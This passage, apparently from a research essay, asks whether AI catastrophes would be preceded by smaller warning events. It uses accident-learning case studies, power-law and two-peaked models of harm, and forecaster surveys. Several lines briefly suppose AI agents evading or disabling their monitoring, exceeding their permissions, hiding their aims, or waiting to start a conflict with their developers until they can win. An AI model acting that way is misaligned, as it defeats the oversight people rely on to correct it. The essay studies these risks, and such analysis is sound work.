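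AI developers would find this method hard to copy. The NRC has engineering models of how a reactor fails, and the law requires plants to report. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute, because resident inspectors at each plant would notice an omission and the penalties are severe. Nobody has a comparable model for an AI agent that slips past its monitoring, or knows how likely the next safeguard would have been to stop it. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful if an agent is trying to get past all of them.

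### The accident pyramid

Safety managers have often counted minor injuries, a simpler method than the NRC's. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Drawn as a pyramid, the ratio suggests that a company can prevent deaths by reducing the small accidents at its base. Later critics, notably the safety engineer Fred Manuele, looked for Heinrich's original records and could not find them. The pyramid would be misleading even if the ratio were accurate.

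The total number of accidents can mislead because it combines accidents with different causes. A refinery might have 1,000 falls a year, of which one in a thousand is fatal, and 20 gas leaks, of which one in twenty is fatal. It should expect two fatal accidents a year. If managers halved the number of falls, total accidents would drop by 49%, but expected fatal accidents would drop only from 2 to 1.5. If they funded this by cutting maintenance, and leaks doubled as a result, total accidents would still be 47% lower than at the start, but expected fatal accidents would rise to 2.5.

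On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history the year before, and managers had taken falling injury rates as evidence that its processes were safe. The tower's earlier start-ups were a better warning. The liquid had risen abnormally high during most of them over the previous five years, but nobody had investigated these events as near misses.

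The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had an even better record on injuries. On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out, killing eleven people. The crew had misread a test meant to show whether the well was sealed. Four months earlier, gas had entered a well under another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after its crew had also become confident that the well was secure. Transocean prepared a warning, but it never reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

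That same month, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Aubrey Daniels' *Wanted*, an article on a management consultancy's site, recounts that the head of Massey Energy, which owned the mine, responded by pointing out that the company's mines had fewer lost-time accidents than the industry as a whole. But a mine safety expert thought the number of safety violations should have closed the mine.

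Small accidents therefore teach people about large ones only where the two share causes. Engineers can learn a great deal about the risk of an explosion from an overfilled tower that happens not to explode, but little from a drop in sprained ankles. The shared cause may not be obvious. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents that seemed unrelated. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The airline looked more closely and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because management emphasized leaving on time so much.

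Haunschild and Sullivan think such discoveries are more likely when accidents vary, because after a run of similar ones people are tempted to blame the pilot and look no further. From 1983 to 1997, US airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. Specialist airlines were the main beneficiaries, while generalist ones learned more from others' experience and from better technology.

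AI accidents can share causes in the same way. An agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake and an agent that deliberately disables its monitoring may both have had more access than their tasks required. A developer who responds to the first accident by limiting access also makes the second less likely. Teaching the model to interpret instructions about files more accurately would not have that benefit.

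### Why people read near misses as successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who worked with Madsen on the airline study, had earlier run experiments on how people judge near misses. In one, students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in some, failed in others, and in the rest was saved from a ruinous fault only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more kindly than the one whose mission failed.

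Dillon and Tinsley also had people control a simulated rover on Mars and decide whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Everyone received the same information about the chance of damage. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. They accepted the stated odds, but those odds felt less dangerous to them.

Surviving a hazard can be a good reason to worry less about it. If you think a rover's chance of damage in a storm is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, your overall estimate is 30%. After one storm without damage, that estimate should fall to about 24%, because the rover is more likely to escape damage if the chance is 10%. The rover experiment ruled out this reasoning by giving participants the odds. Outside a laboratory people seldom know the odds, so some of the confidence that follows a near miss may be justified,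 unless the near miss reveals a weakness nobody knew about.

Dillon and Tinsley later ran experiments with Matthew Cronin that involved hurricanes, cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water drilling. They found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster avoided took fewer precautions afterwards, but people took more when the description drew attention to how close the disaster had come. This fits the airline results, because a fire on board is frightening even if the crew puts it out, while an aircraft that rolls a few metres and stops seems harmless.

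Many AI failures may look like the rolling aircraft. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most serious failures of AI systems in use often look enough like ordinary work that organisations overlook them. They expect people to rely on a system more with each satisfactory answer, faster than its reliability warrants, while severe failures are too rare to correct the impression. The rover's drivers made the same mistake, but here it would build up over thousands of uneventful days. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is.

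### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Repeated good luck can change what a whole organisation regards as normal. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landed too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. According to the Georgetown summary, this kind of approach had worked before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this pattern the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger.

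Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design required that hot gas never damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. The flight had gone well, and as erosion recurred on later flights, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to treat some erosion as acceptable. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, objected that the design allowed for no erosion. He argued that any erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and that nobody understood it well enough to say how far it might go next time.

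In January 1985, a shuttle launch after unusually cold weather produced the worst leak yet past one of the main seals. Thiokol's engineers suspected that the cold had made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly. On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, they advised against launching Challenger the next morning. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

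The engineers' evidence was stronger than it appeared that night. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, some of which took place in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission that investigated the disaster also looked at the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above.

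Vaughan argued that most of the managers were not knowingly breaking rules. They took each safe return with damaged seals as further evidence that such damage was tolerable, and they based their next decision on that evidence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies a similar theory to AI. It describes how organisations with good safety records become complacent and drift away from their written procedures, until something unusual happens and the people running the system can no longer cope. A team whose coding agent exceeds its permissions every week without doing harm could drift in the same way, investigating each case at first, then only logging it, and finally muting the alert.

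Challenger is a hard case for the learning view. The small failures before it had the same cause as the disaster, and the boosters came back after each flight with the evidence in them. Thiokol was already working on a better joint, but NASA kept flying the old one. NASA redesigned the joint after the disaster, but by the time it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, it had again grown used to damage that earlier flights had survived, this time from insulating foam.

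### Which conditions AI meets

AI engineers have some advantages over NASA. They can often keep complete logs, rerun a failure thousands of times from the same starting point, and send a fix to every customer within hours. These abilities would help most with diagnosing and fixing failures, and much less with deciding whether a harmless-looking event deserves an investigation. That decision depends on the people in charge and what they stand to lose, and it went wrong at Texas City and before the Challenger accident.

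AI's greatest disadvantage may be how fast it changes. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and airlines still fly later versions of it, so a lesson about its wings or engines can remain useful for decades. Coal miners lost their lessons by forgetting them, whereas an AI developer might remember a lesson about a model that nobody uses any more. Lessons about permissions, monitoring and staff should last longer than lessons about one model's behaviour, and they are also the most likely to apply to both small and large failures.

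| Condition | Where it helped, or its absence hurt | Does AI meet it? | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent events | Airline crews make a potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights, according to Madsen on Newswise, which gives airlines plenty to study | Yes for ordinary faults, less clearly for attempts to defeat human control | By April 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy could already review 92 incidents in a public database, and saw AI as a possible malicious agent in only two |
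| Shared causes | Airlines learned from near misses of kinds that had caused accidents before, as Georgetown University reports | Partly | Excessive access can contribute to both small and large failures, but a model that misunderstands an order and one that hides its aims need different repairs |
| Independent investigators | Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned from one another largely through outside recommendations and regulation | Partly | Developers often investigate themselves, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and outsiders usually depend on them for access |
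| Reporters protected from blame | The FAA waives most penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly | Partly | California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who raise serious risks from retaliation, but gives developers no comparable immunity for reporting their own errors |
| Slow change in the technology | Aircraft and reactor designs stay in use for decades, so old lessons still apply | No | OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4 in about six years |

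## Smooth and two-peaked distributions of harm

Airlines and coal mines have accidents of many sizes, and their records show roughly how much rarer the large ones are. If AI disasters followed a similar pattern, people could estimate the chance of the largest from the number of smaller ones, and a few decades without many accidents would also suggest a lower risk of extinction. If harm from AI has two peaks, those decades would be much weaker evidence. The mathematics for comparing the two cases is simple, but it relies on numbers that nobody has measured.

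### The power law

The standard model of a smooth spread is a power law. For deaths caused by AI over some period, such as the rest of this century, it takes this form:

N(x) = p(8 billion/x)^a

N(x) is the expected number of events that kill more than x people, and p is the expected number that kill everyone. The exponent a sets how fast events become rarer as the death toll rises. Suppose p is 0.1 and a is 0.5. Humanity is 10,000 times as large as a group of 800,000 people, and the square root of 10,000 is 100, so events that kill more than 800,000 people should be 100 times as common as extinctions. The expected number of these events is therefore 100 times 0.1, or ten. If a is 0.25, they should be only ten times as common as extinctions, and the expected number is one.

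Disasters above this threshold do happen. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, roughly 20 to 40 times the threshold.

Anyone who believes in a smooth power law and a high chance of extinction has to expect many smaller disasters. In one online exchange, a participant gave figures that implied a 6% chance of AI causing extinction within ten years. A critic applied an exponent of 1.6, the average from power laws fitted to deaths in past wars, and calculated that over the same ten years AI should cause about 2.4 disasters that each kill at least a tenth of humanity. The critic mistook this expected number for a probability above 100% and called it impossible. An expected number can exceed one, but hardly anyone expects two such disasters in a decade, so a weaker form of the objection still holds. The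 participant replied that a power law was the wrong model, because a superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or nobody.

Nobody knows the right exponent for AI. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters as the events that killed the largest shares of humanity. Technological disasters killed far fewer people, so an exponent for deaths on this scale has to be estimated from events quite unlike AI accidents. Estimates for the largest events are uncertain even where data are plentiful. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted many kinds of distribution to yearly deaths in conflicts. Among the best fits, the median yearly chance of extinction was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5%, which the analyst thought much too high.

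Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several benchmarks for AI risk, including asteroids, supernovas and a power law for bioterrorism extended to 8 billion deaths. The highest extinction estimate among them was 0.056%. But Freitas Groff noted that the comparison may mislead because AI can act as an agent and may therefore do more damage than an accident.

Even when the distribution is smooth, the largest disasters can account for most expected deaths. With p = 0.1 and a = 0.5, extinction accounts for half of all expected deaths, and events that kill fewer than 800,000 people account for only about 0.5%. People trying to save lives would still have to worry mainly about the largest disasters, even though small ones would be far more common.

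### The two-peaked mixture

A two-peaked model adds a separate chance of extinction to a supply of ordinary accidents. For events that kill at least 80 people, it might look like this:

N(x) = 0.1 + 10(80/x)

The 0.1 is the expected number of extinctions, the same as in the high-risk power law. The other term is the expected number of ordinary accidents, which is ten above 80 deaths but only 0.001 above 800,000. In this model, almost all the expected events above 800,000 deaths are therefore extinctions.

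Soares and Yudkowsky expect something like this. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that superintelligences don't give warning shots, and that any disaster clear enough to be one would almost certainly come from a much less intelligent system. Some forecasters also seem to think AI risk is closer to all-or-nothing than other risks are. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), an AI catastrophe has about a one in two chance of bringing humanity near extinction, compared with about one in thirty for a nuclear catastrophe.

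The table compares the mixture with three power laws. Each figure is the expected number of events over the whole period.

| Deaths | Smooth, high risk (p = 0.1, a = 0.5) | Smooth, high risk, flatter (p = 0.1, a = 0.25) | Smooth, low risk (p = 0.001, a = 0.5) | Two-peaked, high risk (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| More than 8,000 | 100 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
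| More than 800,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| More than 80 million | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Three of the four models predict about ten events above 80 deaths, so nobody could tell them apart by counting small disasters, even though their expected numbers of extinctions differ by a factor of up to 100. The flatter power law also shows that the difference between smooth and two-peaked distributions is partly a matter of degree. As the exponent a approaches zero, the expected number of events above 800,000 deaths approaches p, so nearly every disaster of that size kills everyone.

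### What a quiet period would reveal

Suppose someone gives equal odds to three of these models: the smooth high-risk one with a = 0.5, the smooth low-risk one and the two-peaked one. No event above 800,000 deaths, including extinction, then occurs during the period. If events occur independently, the chance of this is e^(−N), where N is the expected number of such events and e is about 2.718. That chance is about 1 in 22,000 under the smooth high-risk model, where N is 10, and about 90% under each of the other two, where N is 0.1.

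To update, the person multiplies each model's starting probability by the chance of what happened under that model, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability of the smooth high-risk model falls from 33% to about 1 in 40,000, and the other two rise to almost exactly 50% each.

A period without AI disasters is therefore strong evidence against the smooth high-risk model, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the low-risk model and the two-peaked one. Someone who began by thinking the low-risk model nine times as likely as the two-peaked one would still think so afterwards. This is why a long record without disasters would be almost no argument against Yudkowsky. Averaged over the three models, the expected number of extinctions in another period with the same risks would be about 0.05, down from 0.067 before the quiet period.

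The result depends on the exponent. If the smooth high-risk model has a = 0.25, the expected number of events above 800,000 deaths is only one, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. Seeing none would then lower that model's probability from 33% to about 17%, which is still a serious possibility.

How much we can learn from an absence of events also depends on how much of the period has passed. If the risk is constant and only a tenth of the period is over, we would expect just one event so far under the original high-risk model with a = 0.5, and seeing none lowers that model's probability to about 16%. If most of the danger comes later, when AI systems are more capable, we can learn even less from an early absence of events. For that reason, the absence of an AI disaster on this scale up to 2026 is weak evidence.

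One survivable disaster with more than 800,000 deaths in that first tenth would have a much larger effect. The person's probability for the smooth high-risk model would rise from 33% to about 97%, because such an event is unlikely so early under the other two models. The person would then think extinction more likely than before, but would also have reason to expect more survivable disasters to learn from.

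### Smooth expectations and sudden events

Even a smooth power law doesn't guarantee a warning. In the high-risk version with a = 0.5, one in 100 events that kill more than 800,000 people is an extinction. If events come in random order, about 10% of the futures that end in extinction have no earlier disaster of that size. With a = 0.25, about 66% have none, because such disasters are rarer and one in ten of them is an extinction. A person could hold the smooth view, give extinction a 10% chance and still expect no large disaster beforehand.

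Average harm across possible futures can also rise gradually when the harm in each future is sudden. Suppose an AI system is certain to kill everyone at some point in the next ten years, and each year is equally likely. Expected deaths rise by 800 million a year and reach 4 billion after five years, but at that point everyone has died in half of the possible futures and nobody has died in the other half. A forecaster's p(doom) could rise just as steadily without the forecaster predicting that harm will grow steadily.

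Steady progress in what AI can do also doesn't mean that harm will grow steadily. A bridge loaded one kilogram at a time bends slightly with each kilogram until it breaks. Similarly, each new AI model might be only a little more likely than the last to win a conflict with its developers. If models started such conflicts regardless of their chances, people would see many failed attempts first, but if they waited until they were likely to succeed, the harm would come all at once.

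### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, written for his research institute, MIRI, gives another reason to doubt that gradual improvement would help much. In it, a company plans to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets, and the head of the project has hardly thought about people trying to cheat them. An investor named Amber hopes that some good advice could raise the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that improvements multiply the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds of failure start at 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice multiplies the odds of success by five, the odds of failure are still 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%.

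The same fivefold improvement in the odds would matter greatly to a project nearer the middle. A 15% chance of success means odds of about 0.18 to 1, and multiplying them by five gives about 0.88 to 1, or a 47% chance. At the safe end the effect is small again, since a project with a 99% chance of success would rise only to 99.8%. On a graph, the chance of success forms an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

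The curve only converts odds into probabilities, but Yudkowsky's view of where AI developers are on it is open to dispute. If they are far down the left side, repairing one more fault barely changes the chance of survival, though many repairs together can change it a lot. Starting from odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against, six fivefold improvements raise the chance of success to only about 1.5%, and four more raise it to 91%. Someone who stopped after six because the percentage had hardly moved would have stopped too early. This assumes that each improvement multiplies the odds, and Coral doubts that people can add security to a badly conceived project bit by bit.

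The curve also suggests how two peaks might arise. Suppose someone has no idea how hard it is to make AI safe, and thinks the odds of success could be anywhere from a million to one against to a million to one in favour, with each tenfold step equally likely. In about 84% of that range, the chance of success is either below 10% or above 90%. This person would believe humanity is probably either nearly safe or nearly doomed, without knowing which. It can still make sense to plan for the middle of the range, where an extra improvement does the most good.

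### Futures between the peaks

Many people doubt that so little lies between minor harm and extinction. Kokotajlo expected a gap because he thought the range between harmless and unstoppable systems was narrow. A commenter on *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* accepted that the range may be narrow if the system has to take over a country, but not if it only has to kill many people or frighten those who hear about it. The commenter also asked whether the claim would be true of humans. It seems not to be, since many people have started wars or carried out massacres without coming close to ruling the world.

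Human misuse could also fill the gap between the peaks without changing the chance of a sudden takeover. For example, a terrorist might use AI to help make a pathogen that kills millions, even though no AI system had tried to gain power. This would be a mid-sized event in any count of deaths from AI, but it would reveal little about takeover. A distribution that combines many causes can look smooth even if each cause has its own typical size. The sudden view could therefore be right even without a gap, as long as there is a large danger that has little to do with the mid-sized disasters.

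Other critics consider how good the future will be, not only how many people die. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, the blogger Lovre expects a future more like the present, in which many parties compromise, than the common story in which AI either kills everyone or brings near-utopia. Lovre gives several reasons. Weaker AI systems will have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, before anyone builds a system that could permanently disempower humanity. Abilities may also develop unevenly, so an AI could be superhuman at mathematics but at little else. Alignment may be fairly easy, but people probably won't use it to pursue extremely ambitious moral goals. Humans may also find it easier to trade with AI systems than many people suppose.

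The essay calls this a quick list and doesn't try to prove it. The argument about resilience matters most for accidents, because it describes how earlier systems could protect people from later ones. The other points could all be true without any warning shots happening. For example, if AI systems came to own most of the world's resources and treated humans decently, people might lose half of what the future could have offered them without anyone dying. The distribution of future value would then have plenty of probability in the middle, even if the distribution of deaths still had two peaks.

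Some outcomes are hard to place on either scale. *A Medium Scenario* (2025) uses "medium" for futures in which AI has large effects but nobody builds superintelligence. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways the arrival of highly capable AI could go badly, and warns that measures against one might make another worse. For example, a government might concentrate control over AI in a few hands to prevent an accident, and so make an abuse of power more likely. A single scale of harm hides such trade-offs because it gives equally bad futures the same score, however different they are.

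### Spreading doubt over the steps

Critics can also question how high the peak at catastrophe should be, for example by dividing the argument for catastrophe into steps and looking for weak ones. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) does this with a chain that runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, assigns probabilities to the steps. It starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six things must all happen before an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe. The essay surveys 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk on how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. Their average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying the averages for all the steps gives 18.7%.

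The author thought this figure hid how much people disagreed, so a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in more than half of these simulated worlds, and the essay's headline estimate is 1.6%. Low answers have a large effect because a single one can make the whole product small, while even an answer of 100% leaves it unchanged.

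The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds across the essay's simulated worlds. It describes something like a typical world and gives little weight to the few very dangerous ones, so it differs from the chance of catastrophe in the ordinary sense, which is the simple average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether humanity faces a 1% risk or a 50% risk. The chance of catastrophe is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%. In the essay's simulation, the simple average was about 9.6%, six times the 1.6% figure.

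Mixing different people's answers can also make the average estimate too low. Suppose a pessimist gives each of the six steps 95% and an optimist gives each 20%. Multiplying each person's answers gives about 74% and 0.006%, which average 37%. If a computer picks each step at random from one or the other, the average product is only 3.6%, because most of the mixtures contain some of the optimist's low answers. Mixing would be reasonable if one person's answers to different steps were unrelated, but they probably share a cause. When commenters raised this, the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead. The geometric figure rose to about 2.3% and the simple average to about 17%, close to the 18.7% that the essay had set out to correct.

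Carlsmith's six steps lead either to a catastrophe or to no catastrophe, so they can't show how likely middling harm is. But the essay does show that someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance overall while believing that the real risk is probably much lower or much higher. It recommends spending far more on finding out which is true, and the quiet-period calculation suggests that waiting would be a poor way to find out.

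### Dragon kings among nuclear accidents

Real accident records sometimes contain a separate group of extreme events. Statisticians call an event a "dragon king" if it seems too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked for dragon kings among 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014. For some of these, they had a measure of the radiation released, on a scale where each extra point means ten times as much. Accidents that scored between 2 and 5 followed a power law. Only four scored higher, all between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union.

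A power law fitted to the smaller accidents would not have predicted four accidents so large. Wheatley and colleagues compared a plain power law with a mixture that added a separate cluster at the top, much like the two-peaked model above. The mixture fitted better. If there were no separate cluster, an improvement that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that beyond some threshold an accident becomes uncontrollable, as one failure sets off others.

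The evidence is limited because the test used only 15 accidents, including the four extreme ones. It is weaker still for financial damage, where chance would produce such results about 10% of the time. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) tested the nuclear data further and concluded that the largest accidents were dragon kings, but noted that its tests had less power among the 20 largest events.

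Nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island are more troubling for the learning view. Wheatley and colleagues found that, among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But very large accidents became a bigger part of the distribution, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents in their data. They suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents without curbing extreme ones. Alternatively, the industry may have just reported more small accidents after 1980, which would lower the median without any change in safety. Accidents also became less frequent per reactor, so operators may well have learned something useful even if the worst accidents remained as bad as before.

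Dragon kings show that an industry can have both ordinary accidents and a separate class of runaway disasters, but they don't show that AI is such an industry. If it is, the danger point would be an obvious candidate for the threshold. Three Mile Island was one of the four extreme releases, yet it did little harm to anyone's health, and the whole nuclear industry could study it. People might not have that advantage with AI.

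### What survivors cannot observe

Wheatley and colleagues could measure the four largest releases because nearly everyone survived even Chernobyl. Extinction would leave nobody to record it, so a power law fitted to past disasters cannot include one. Anyone who examines human history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk of extinction was tiny or enormous.

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from their own survival. Some treat it as ordinary evidence of safety, as the quiet-period calculation did. Others say survivors should ignore it, because they could not have observed anything else. On the second view, the only evidence left is the absence of survivable disasters, which is nearly certain under the two-peaked model and about 91% likely under the smooth low-risk model. A quiet period would then slightly favour the two-peaked model, by about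 52% to 48%.

The choice makes little difference there because both models give humanity at least a 90% chance of surviving. It would matter much more for a model with a 90% chance of extinction. On the ordinary view, survival would favor a model in which extinction is almost impossible over this one by about ten to one, while on the other view it would favor neither. This problem affects near misses less because people survive them and can count them. But the two-peaked model predicts very few near misses of the relevant kind, so a low count would not rule it out.

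## What forecasters expect between minor harm and extinction

Researchers can't measure how often extinction happens, so they ask people to estimate how likely it is. If they also ask about smaller disasters, they can work out roughly how people think the likelihood of a disaster changes with its size. The answers are only opinions, but they come from people who have thought about both smaller disasters and extinction.

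### How often a catastrophe would kill everyone

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts or superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute, including the median answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

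| Cause, by 2100 | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to cause human extinction. Nuclear experts may see less of a contrast, since they put the probability of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' figure.

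Participants disagreed about how an AI catastrophe would end. Some argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others thought it might use up resources people need to survive, or make the Earth uninhabitable.

If one catastrophe in four is an extinction, the other three leave survivors, so neither group treats a few deaths and extinction as the only possible outcomes. But the higher the ratio of extinctions to catastrophes, the smaller the share of the worst disasters that would leave anyone to learn from them. The ratio doesn't cover disasters that kill fewer than 800 million people, and most of the useful lessons would have to come from those.

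Dividing one median by another also gives only a rough estimate. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 5% respectively. The medians are 10% and 1%, which implies one extinction in ten catastrophes, but the forecasters' own ratios are one in one, one in 100 and one in four.

The ratio also depends on the period. For the period to 2030, the superforecasters' medians imply one extinction per 100 AI catastrophes, so they seem to think humanity would probably survive an early one. However, their ratio for nuclear catastrophes also rises with time, from one in 500 by 2030 to one in 54 by 2100, so part of the pattern may come from how people handle very small probabilities.

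### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since asked about much smaller disasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 2% and the median superforecaster gave 0.88%, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

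If events occur independently, a 62% chance of at least one means that about one is expected. The number experts expect therefore falls only about fiftyfold as the death threshold rises 16-million-fold, from 50 to 800 million. If it fell by the same proportion with each tenfold rise in deaths, experts would expect about 0.1 disasters above 800,000 deaths by 2050, only five times the number they expect above 800 million. This resembles the flatter power law discussed earlier, under which most extinctions come without a large disaster first.

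The fall may not be even, though. Forecasters could give the same two answers if they held a two-peaked view of the risk, in which a separate danger accounts for the 2%. They could also give them if they believed AI will cause either no such events or dozens, in which case the expected number is well above one. To tell these beliefs apart, FRI would have to ask about disasters that kill a hundred thousand or ten million people.

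Some LEAP forecasters wrote that they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. This is the learning view, and it was one reason they thought a catastrophe of that size less likely. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

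For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They also assigned probability to both middling and catastrophic severity, which fits a smooth distribution better than a two-peaked one. But the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an expert could expect several catastrophic outcomes without expecting AI to kill anyone.

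None of these figures shows whether a warning would come before the catastrophe. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before humans lose any plausible chance of stopping a hostile AI, some AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the 9/11 attacks did. One person's guess is weak evidence, but this one is more relevant to the dispute than a death count, because a near-disaster could frighten people without killing anyone.

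### Averages and individuals

AI Impacts is a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,704 respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, including good and bad ones, of machines that can outperform humans at every task.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
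| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

On average, respondents gave the most probability to an "on balance good" future and steadily less to worse outcomes, down to extinction. This average doesn't show how individuals spread their probabilities. It would be the same if 23% of respondents were certain of an extremely good future, 9% were certain of an extremely bad one, and the rest were equally sure of something in between.

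Respondents' median probabilities were 15% for an "on balance bad" outcome and 20% for a neutral one. AI Impacts reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome.

Individual respondents spread their probability less evenly than the average suggests. At least half gave an extremely good future a 10% chance or less, so the rest must have averaged at least 36% to bring the mean to 23%. Most respondents therefore probably gave substantial weight to outcomes between the extremes, while a minority put much of their probability on one extreme.

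We can learn little from these answers about how many deaths respondents expect, because AI Impacts asked about the long run. A respondent who expected an AI disaster to kill ten million people and centuries of prosperity to follow could still answer "extremely good".

### Two peaks in a poll

Some people think opinion about AI risk is itself two-peaked. In one online discussion, a participant cited a p(doom) poll in which the lowest and highest answers were the most popular, and concluded that people must be using fundamentally different methods. Someone replied that the poll's answer ranges could have produced both peaks.

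The reply measured opinion in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2 and 1% about −4.6. The scale is unbounded, so "below 1%" covers everything from just under one in 100 to less than one in a billion. The reply found that the poll was consistent with a single bell curve centred on −2.5, or about 8%, with a standard deviation of 5.

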